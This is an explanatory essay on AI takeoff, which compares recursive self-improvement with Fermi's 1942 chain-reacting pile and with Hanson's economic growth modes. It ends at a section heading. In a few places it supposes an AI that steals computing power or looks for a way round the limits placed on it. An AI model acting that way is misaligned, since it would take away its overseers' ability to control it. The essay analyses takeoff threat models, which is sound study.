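# Nuclear chain reactions and economic growth modes as analogies for AI takeoff

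## Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and the 2008 debate

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most takeoff scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which AI contributes to research that produces more capable AI, which then contributes more. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the rapidly accelerating progress it might drive is called an intelligence explosion.

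No earlier takeoff exists to study, so much of the argument has relied on comparisons with other processes that sped up. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to a fission chain reaction, in which a very small increase in the number of further fissions each fission causes can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. The economist Robin Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence to the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which moved the human economy to a much faster rate of growth. They debated this at length in 2008, in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

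Writers differ in how broadly they define "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky reserved the term for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms, and he objected to applying it to things like humans inventing farming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. The broader definition fits current practice better, since AI already helps write the code for new AI systems.

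### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the 2008 debate. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good published in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. It runs as follows:

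1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the fourth step of his argument, he leaves unstated that each better machine must itself design a better one.

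Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first such machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if people could build a human-level one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even, and expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about neural networks has proved much more accurate.

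In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could see which premise to attack. He started from a machine somewhat more intelligent than its human designers and supposed that each machine builds a successor significantly more intelligent than itself. After enough generations this produces superintelligence, unless disaster, deliberate prevention or lack of interest stops the series. The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

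The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if it doesn't correlate with skill at design, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow, so there is no intelligence explosion. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because his premises establish that a feedback loop exists but not how large the gain from each cycle is.

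Chalmers added that the loop could begin without a machine smarter than people. A much weaker system would be enough if it could produce a significantly better one that could do the same again, though he knew of no clear example.

### Three questions about takeoff

Good's argument also has no timescale and doesn't cover who would own the machines. Later writers addressed both questions but often treated them as one. When Econlib (2013), an economics site, announced the free e-book of the debate, it sided with Hanson's view that superintelligence, if it came, would come in "a gradual and decentralized manner". It presented the alternative as a sudden "foom", the debate's slang for a very fast and local intelligence explosion, with a dramatic advantage for the first mover. This framing pairs gradual with decentralised and sudden with a single winner. The pairings may be right, but they need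 an argument, because three separate questions are involved.

One question in the debate is how fast growth becomes. In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson extrapolated from past speed-ups and expected the next one to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month. Calling his side "slow takeoff" therefore leaves out most of what he predicted.

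Another question is whether there is a sharp threshold, a point at which a small change in conditions produces a different kind of behaviour. This is separate from the question of speed, though the two are easy to confuse. If a savings account earns 3% a year and charges 3.1% in fees, the balance shrinks. If the fees fall to 2%, the account crosses a sharp threshold and the balance grows, but at 1% a year it takes about seventy years to double. Growth can also become fast without crossing a sharp threshold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a gradual scenario in which AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace, accelerates over time and ends up doubling in months or less.

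The last question is whether one project or system outgrows the rest of the world, which is called a local takeoff, or growth spreads across many firms and countries. Yudkowsky observed that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

The speed of a takeoff affects how local it is. A project six months ahead of its rivals is 64 times as capable as they are if capability doubles every month, but only about 3.5% more capable if it doubles every ten years. This holds only while the improvements stay inside the project. If rivals can copy or buy them, everyone speeds up together, and even a very fast takeoff need not be local.

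The answers may also depend on which part of AI development the loop runs through. Forethought distinguishes a loop in software, where training a new leading model takes about three months, from loops in chip design and in chip production, where building a new factory takes years. An explosion in software alone could be the most sudden, and would concentrate power in the hands of whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms. One that needed all three loops would probably be the least sudden and would spread power across the industrial base. Here suddenness and concentration do go together, for two reasons that can be checked. Longer delays make an explosion less sudden, and a loop that requires more parties to cooperate spreads power more widely.

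### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of a feedback loop with a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, total receipts grow linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, the payments themselves grow. The holding then increases by a fixed share of its current size each year, which produces the exponential curve of compound interest.

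A third possibility is that the share itself rises as the total grows. One equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives as the standard starting point for models of recursive self-improvement, covers all three cases:

dA/dt = c·A^p

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, c is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. Growth is linear when p = 0, because there is no feedback, and exponential when p = 1. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite in the equation at a finite date.

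All three curves in the table start at a level of 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year (c = 0.1). The hyperbolic curve uses p = 2.

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

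Doubling times show the difference more clearly. The linear curve takes 10 years to double the first time, 20 the second and 40 the third. The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbolic curve takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25. After two years the exponential and hyperbolic columns differ by only about 2%, so a short run of early data is of little use for distinguishing them.

An early argument about AI has the same shape as the last column. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion, as distinct from Good's intelligence explosion, and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a short version from 1996, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next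 doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and in 2008 he called the reasoning horrifyingly naive, though he kept its central point that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity in such models as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier date, when a physical or practical limit takes over. A hyperbola can still be the best description of growth until then, and that growth might cover a very large range of capability.

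Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If dA/dt equals A multiplied by its logarithm, A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. The shape of a growth curve also doesn't determine its speed at a given moment. An economy that doubles every month is growing exponentially, yet it is growing far faster than one on a hyperbolic path whose next doubling will take a century.

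### The participants and the course of the debate

Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked on the theory of self-improving AI and how to make such an AI safe. By 2013 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that published the collected debate. In 2008 the two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias.

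Hanson and Yudkowsky had already discussed the subject at a conference in Oxford. Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fit past growth rates. Yudkowsky recalled being surprised, because he had never thought that his view ought to produce numbers.

The written debate began in June 2008, when Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that the innovations with by far the largest net impact had been those that changed how fast other innovations accumulated. On 20 June he followed this with a forecast based on past changes in growth. Yudkowsky responded on 23 June with a first, partial statement of his views, and Hanson replied the same day.

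The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until it can take over most of the world's industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky set out his case in a series of posts, including "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, contributed two guest posts on brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. The economist James Miller contributed one guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots".

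The 2013 volume has 62 chapters, which are not in strict chronological order, since the June exchange comes after the opening posts of November. It also includes later material, such as the transcript of a live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and Yudkowsky's long technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In two of the posts from December 2008, the debaters, who fully agreed on this point, urge readers to have their bodies frozen at death.

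Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much else. On 18 November Hanson listed the views he thought they shared: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not appear within a century, some people should already be working out how to make it friendly, and long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, but not strongly so. They differed modestly on how machine intelligence would first be achieved. Hanson thought it would probably be through brain emulation, while Yudkowsky thought it would probably be through a program that people wrote directly.

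Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. That one estimate combines all three questions about takeoff, so it is hard to tell from the numbers alone which of those questions they disagreed on.

Hanson thought they disagreed because he relied on concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth, while Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had largely worked out himself. Yudkowsky answered that this gave him too much credit, since the intelligence explosion was Good's idea and many AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson replied that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics, and asked for the best statement of the case so that he could criticise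 it.

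## The fission pile and the multiplication factor

Yudkowsky's best-known analogy for an intelligence explosion is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Physicists then called reactors piles, and this one was a heap of graphite and uranium bricks. Yudkowsky used the analogy to argue that small, steady additions to a system can abruptly change how it behaves.

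### What k measures

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some leave the pile, some are absorbed by atoms that don't split, and others split further uranium nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook* (Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan, 2019) defines it equivalently as the size of one generation of neutrons divided by the size of the previous one. A pile with k below 1 is subcritical, and any chain that starts in it dies out. If k is 1 or more, the reaction sustains itself.

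The value of k depends on the pile's size and materials. A larger pile has less surface area relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons leaks out and k is higher. Cadmium absorbs neutrons and lowers k. Fermi's team could therefore raise k in small steps by adding a layer of bricks or pulling a cadmium-coated rod a little further out.

Suppose k is 0.9994. One neutron then leads on average to 0.9994 neutrons in the next generation, 0.9994² in the one after, and so on. The chain produces an average total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 neutrons including the original, before it dies out. If k is 1.0006, each generation is on average 0.06% larger than the last, so the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,156 generations (ln 2 divided by ln 1.0006).

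| Generations | Neutrons per original neutron, k = 0.9994 | Neutrons per original neutron, k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 1,156 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 403 |

After ten generations the two piles are almost indistinguishable. The gap between them becomes enormous only because neutrons go through so many generations. The number of generations also matters a good deal when improvements to a computer program are what multiplies.

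### The experiment of 2 December 1942

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) tells the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. The pile stood in a squash court under the stands of the university's stadium. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

He could be that exact because his team measured the pile as they built it. According to Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), they left a piece of indium foil near the centre every night and checked in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The radioactivity rose ever more steeply and was awkward to extrapolate, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's radioactivity, a ratio that falls to zero at the critical point.

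| Layer | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius² (cm²) ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

A straight line through the ratios for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56. Anyone who plotted the right quantity could therefore see the threshold approaching well in advance, a point that later critics of sudden takeoff have emphasized.

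The team kept cadmium in the pile while they finished the 57th layer. On the morning of 2 December they removed all of it except one rod, and at 10:37 Fermi had George Weil, the physicist in charge of that rod, pull it part of the way out. The counters clicked faster and the pen of the chart recorder moved up. Fermi said the reaction was not yet self-sustaining and pointed to the place on the graph where the line would level off, which it did. The same thing happened each time Weil pulled the rod further, until an automatic safety rod, whose trigger point was set too low, slammed in and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

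The pile levels off because k is below 1. Uranium constantly gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and in a subcritical pile each one starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons. With k at 0.99, the pile settles at 100 times the level of this natural source, and with k at 0.999, it settles at 1,000 times.

At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) records that he told his colleague Arthur Compton, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." In Yudkowsky's account, the multiplication factor k was now 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the twenty-eight minutes that Fermi let the pile run. That is fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

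Some of these figures are uncertain. Fermi's report gives the multiplication factor with all the cadmium out as 1.0006 and the corresponding doubling time as about one minute. It also mentions a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which ordinarily means the time to grow by a factor of 2.718. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, describes relaxation time as the time to double, which may be how two minutes became the doubling time. The length of the run is also uncertain, since the official start time is now 3:36, which would leave only seventeen minutes before the shutdown at 3:53. These uncertainties don't change Yudkowsky's point, but they do affect the next calculation.

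### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

If 1,156 generations take two minutes, one generation takes about 0.1 seconds. With Fermi's one-minute doubling, it takes about 0.05 seconds. Both are surprisingly long, because Bays and colleagues put a neutron's lifetime in this kind of reactor at around a ten-thousandth of a second.

The explanation is that a small share of the neutrons come late. More than 99% are prompt neutrons, which fly out at the moment of fission. The rest come from fragments of the split nucleus, which decay some seconds or even a minute later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) works through an example in which prompt neutrons take 0.00005 seconds per generation, and 0.65% of neutrons are delayed by an average of 12.5 seconds:

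0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s

Less than one percent of the neutrons are delayed, but they account for almost all of the average generation time. With a generation time of 0.0813 seconds, a pile at k = 1.0006 doubles in about 94 seconds, which is between Fermi's figure and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's numbers are therefore accurate enough for his argument.

Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* why the delayed neutrons mattered for safety. The pile's k was only 0.9946 counting prompt neutrons alone, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed neutrons and could grow only as they were emitted. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. From the half watt at which the team stopped, the pile would have passed 500 watts after one second and 500 kilowatts after two, if nothing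 intervened.

Engineers call a reactor prompt critical when its prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. With 0.65% of neutrons delayed, this happens at a k of about 1.0065. Fermi's pile was therefore less than a tenth of the way from k = 1, where growth begins, to prompt criticality, where growth becomes too fast for people to control. Fermi knew about the delay beforehand. The Smyth Report reprints measurements from May 1942 of delayed neutrons with half-lives of up to 57 seconds.

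Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, the university's students would have suffered for it. This overstates the danger of one layer. According to Fermi's report, the finished pile was about one layer past the critical size, and if further layers had each added about as much to k, he would have needed about ten more to make the pile prompt critical. At layer 57, a disaster was more likely to come from leaving the pile unattended. If its power doubled every minute, it would go from half a watt to 200 watts in under nine minutes. When the team ran it at 200 watts on 12 December, they went no higher for fear of irradiating people outside the building. Yudkowsky's 2013 version, in which an ignorant Fermi keeps adding bricks to see what happens, describes the physics more accurately.

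### From Turing's minds to Yudkowsky's machines

Alan Turing compared minds to fission piles before AI existed as a field, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He likened an idea entering a mind from outside to a neutron entering a pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, since an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply, but that in a small proportion of minds one idea can set off a whole theory. He judged animal minds to be very definitely subcritical and asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

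In Turing's comparison, which concerned creativity, ideas multiply inside an unchanging mind much as neutrons multiply inside an unchanging pile. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky instead compared neutrons to improvements that an AI makes to itself. He drew two lessons from Fermi's pile. The first is that the slow pace of AI research is no guide to the pace of a finished AI. Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it was built, events inside it ran at the pace of nuclear reactions. The second is that one self-improvement triggering 0.9994 further improvements on average is hugely different from one triggering 1.0006. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily, and AI developers might do the same.

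*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which Yudkowsky posted on 24 November 2008 during the debate with Hanson, put the pile in a longer list of ways progress can jump. A cascade is one development leading to a different one, as farming led to writing. A cycle is a repeatable step whose output becomes its own input, and the pile was his example. He called the analogy with AI "inexact" and left it to the reader. According to a summary, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his post of 1 December, made the much bolder claim that a process that improves other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when turned on itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely.

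Four days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed telling strong feedback loops from weak ones by changing the output and seeing how much the rate of progress responds. He applied this test to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Chip engineers use computers, so better chips give them some help in designing the next ones. But he guessed that if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, the doubling time would rise from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen, and that computers from ten years ahead would shorten it to about seventeen. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips, chips six doublings faster would speed up their progress 64 times. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together, but he had no data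 from inside the company, and his estimates for Moore's law remain guesses.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had expanded the single threshold into three regimes. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might exist but not be worth its cost. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", the prompt k is much greater than 1. An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, without waiting for new chip factories, which correspond to the delayed neutrons in a fission pile.

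*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, uses reactors to make a different point, about engineering. Its main nuclear example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which it uses to show that a reactor is hard to control because its reactions are much faster than its operators, amplify themselves and leave little margin for error. This argument doesn't depend on AI having a k, so objections to the multiplication factor mostly don't affect it.

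### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky didn't set the earlier argument out as premises, and in 2013 he added a footnote saying that he intended no argument by analogy. Even so, his texts give the pile more work to do than mere decoration, and the reasoning seems to be this:

1. Improvements to an AI bring about further improvements, so the process has an average multiplication factor.
2. Below 1 the improvements die out, and above 1 they keep growing.
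3. Ordinary research can push the factor past 1 in small steps.
4. Beyond that point each cycle is short, because it runs at the speed of computers and doesn't wait for people.
5. An AI could therefore go from slow to very fast progress without any comparably large change in what its developers do.

Improvements are harder to count than neutrons because they aren't alike. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over. Each improvement has to be a new invention, and discoveries have no common unit in which to add them up. He concluded that a self-improving AI would not show the pile's almost perfectly smooth growth at a calculable rate. To get around this, he set aside the details and asked for the AI's average multiplication factor.

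An average k can still be useful, but small differences in it matter much less than they do in the pile. The difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006 matters after thousands of generations. If an AI project gets through ten rounds of improvement, those two values give almost the same result, and k would have to be about 1.07 for the tenth round's gain to be double the original. The ordinary unevenness of research, with a good idea one month and none the next, would swamp a difference of 0.0012. The threshold at 1 is still real, but over a few rounds the results change only gradually as k crosses it.

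The second premise is arithmetic as long as k stays constant. "Flatline or FOOM" goes beyond it, and working reactors are an obvious counterexample. A power station keeps k at exactly 1 for long stretches, though that value is supposed to be almost impossible to hit. Operators adjust the controls, and, as Bays and colleagues explain, designers want a rise in power or temperature to lower k. A process with enough negative feedback settles at the threshold without luck. Yudkowsky's 2013 report contains a possible reply. Unlike uranium bricks, which don't try to push a cadmium rod back out, an AI that wanted to improve might look for a way round whatever was limiting it. That is a reason to doubt that the limits would hold, but it assumes the AI is already capable enough to get round them.

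Yudkowsky's example of a self-improvement loop with k below 1 was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more speed. Under generous assumptions, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules, but it also ran out of useful changes. These cases are consistent with a threshold somewhere above them, but they don't show that one exists within reach, and in 2008 nobody had an example of a self-improving program with k above 1.

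A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* noticed that its Fermi story is awkward. Fermi is the hero because he had a well-tested theory that gave a precise prediction, but in the commenter's view it was Hanson who claimed to be reasoning from an established theory. Another reader answered that Hanson's theory was nothing like Fermi's, since it drew a rough line through a few historical events and had no mechanism. Both readers were right that a well-tested theory was missing. Fermi's colleagues had built thirty smaller piles that were never meant to go critical, and even so the final pile reached criticality at about three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. This did not surprise them because they measured as they went. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that we know too little about how minds work to make judgments like Fermi's.

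The real physics complicates the premise about speed the most. The pace of neutrons between collisions suggests generations of a ten-thousandth of a second, but the actual average was hundreds of times longer because fewer than 1% of the neutrons, called delayed neutrons, came from a slow process. Similarly, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person doesn't have research cycles a million times shorter if some necessary step takes weeks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows the term "generation time" from chain reactions to make this point. A slow step no longer sets the pace once it can be skipped. Neutron chains grow much faster when they can sustain themselves without the delayed neutrons, and an AI might likewise speed up once it could make enough progress through software alone, which Yudkowsky's term "prompt critical" describes well.

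The speed of growth depends on the length of each cycle as well as on k. A savings account that grows by 1% a year has a higher k per cycle than the pile had, and the pile doubled in minutes only because its cycles were so short.

### Whether intelligence would change its own k

The most serious objection to the analogy is that the number of neutrons in a pile is separate from the multiplication factor, k, whereas in a self-improving AI one quantity may play both roles. In Fermi's pile, the bricks and rods set k. A thousandfold increase in neutrons didn't change it, because neutrons don't add bricks or pull out rods. In an intelligence explosion, the ability to improve AI grows, and that ability also helps determine how much the next round achieves. Fire is a closer comparison in this respect, because burning releases heat and heat makes things burn faster.

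This weakens the analogy without settling the argument in either side's favour. If k can change as the AI improves, it can go up because better researchers find better improvements, or down because the easy improvements run out. Suppose that the first improvement has a size of 1, and that k starts at 1.05 and then either falls by 0.01 a round, stays constant, or rises by 0.01 a round. The improvements then have these sizes:

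| Round | k falling | k constant | k rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 2.65 | 14.6 |

All three cases start with k above 1. If k falls, it drops below 1 after a few rounds and the process dies out, although an observer at round 5 would have seen only growth. If k rises, growth is faster than exponential, which Fermi's pile never showed. Whether k rises or falls matters more than whether it starts slightly above 1, and the pile offers no evidence about how k would change in AI development. Later economic models reduce the question to a single parameter, the returns to software research, which people can at least try to measure.

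Some reactors don't have a fixed k, and a defender of the pile analogy could cite them. In power reactors, Bays and colleagues write, a change in power almost instantly changes the fuel's temperature, which changes k. Fission also leaves behind xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and can keep a reactor from restarting for some time after a shutdown. Fermi's half-watt experiment produced too little power for these effects to matter much. But a power reactor with feedback is a different analogy, and in most designs it suggests growth that slows itself, since the feedback lowers k as power rises. Chernobyl's reactor was a dangerous exception, because at low power extra steam in the cooling water raised k.

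The pile still shows that behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in effort, and that someone who understands the mechanism of a feedback loop can predict a change that someone who watches only its past output can miss. Both points usefully correct the habit of assuming that steady input gives steady progress. The analogy is not evidence that AI research is near such a change, or that growth after it would be fast. Yudkowsky came to think that the growth of an AI that reinvests its gains was closer to a problem in economics than to one in physics, because an AI, like a firm, would look for the investments with the best return.

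## Growth modes in economic history

Hanson worked out his analogy ten years before he debated Yudkowsky, using estimates of economic output going back two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided this history into growth modes, long eras in which the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate. He named them hunting, farming and industry, and found that farming and industry each grew over a hundred times faster than the mode before. Another speed-up of that size would make the economy double every week or two.

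Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time fell as he revised the paper. In June 1998, when he announced an early version in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the version of 3 May 2000, which supplies the figures below, his estimate was 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

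### The 54 data points

World product is the market value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody measured it until the last century or two, so older figures come from indirect evidence. Hanson took most of his figures from the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong (1998) multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. His population figures came from the economist Michael Kremer, who used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BC onwards and a 1960 article by Edward Deevey for earlier dates.

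DeLong estimated income before 1820 by extending a modern pattern backwards. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relation to the population growth of earlier eras. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objects that the pattern comes from a period when people were escaping subsistence and may not hold for earlier eras, when they were stuck there. DeLong also had output grow by an extra factor of four between 1800 and 2000, as a rough allowance for better and more varied goods.

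For the oldest part of the series, Hanson replaced Deevey's three figures, which he considered forty-year-old speculation, with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points, which he expressed as the equivalent number of people living at subsistence. Only two of these points are older than 10,000 BC, so more than 99% of the time span depends on them.

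Roodman doubts both estimates. Geneticists inferred the first from the DNA of living people, which gives evidence about the size of the breeding population they descend from, but many more people may have been alive. The second comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, whose stated area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people instead of half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. If the density is correct, there were more people in 750,000 BC than the 4 million usually estimated for 10,000 BC, and the later part of the hunting era had no net growth.

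Using Deevey's estimate makes less difference. His figure of 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC implies five doublings by 10,000 BC, or one every 198,000 years, which is close to Hanson's result. Both are guesses, though, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

### Combining the modes

Hanson's simplest model treats world product as a sum of exponential terms, each of which doubles at its own constant pace. A large, slow-growing term dominates until a small, fast-growing one overtakes it. Hanson chose the terms that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% error counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950.

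Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year term, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode with output x and a new mode with output y:

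C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is almost equal to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly once the new mode overtakes the old. When a is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the change is gradual. Applying the formula twice combines three modes.

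The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, where the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). For that weight to rise from 10% to 90%, the ratio y^a/x^a has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes about 6.3/a doublings of the new mode. The last column of the table applies this to Hanson's estimates.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Exponent a | Growth in world product | Time for weight to go from 10% to 90% |
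|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – | 8.9 doublings | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | 7.6 doublings | 2,400 years (under 3 doublings) |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | over 9.2 doublings | 430 years (67 doublings) |

The transition to industry took fewer years than the transition to farming, but it was far more gradual relative to how fast the new mode grew. Hanson thought this made sense because farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

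This version had an average error of 1.7%, and its total squared error was 8.5% smaller than that of the four-term sum. Both models have eight adjustable numbers. The improvement is small, and Hanson prefers the CES version largely because it removes the 58-year term.

Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. In a March 2000 mailing-list message titled *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he explained that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when growth is only half as fast as it will be at the end. This is consistent with the weighted average above, which gives a doubling time of about 12.5 years in 2020, when the two modes have equal weight.

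The model therefore predicted that growth would keep accelerating within the industrial mode. It implies a doubling time of about 13 years for 2000 to 2019. Roodman's figures show that world product took 19 years to double, or about 16 with an allowance for quality at DeLong's rate. This slower growth is a reason to distrust the 6.3-year doubling time, the starting point for all of Hanson's shortest forecasts.

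### Extrapolating to the next mode

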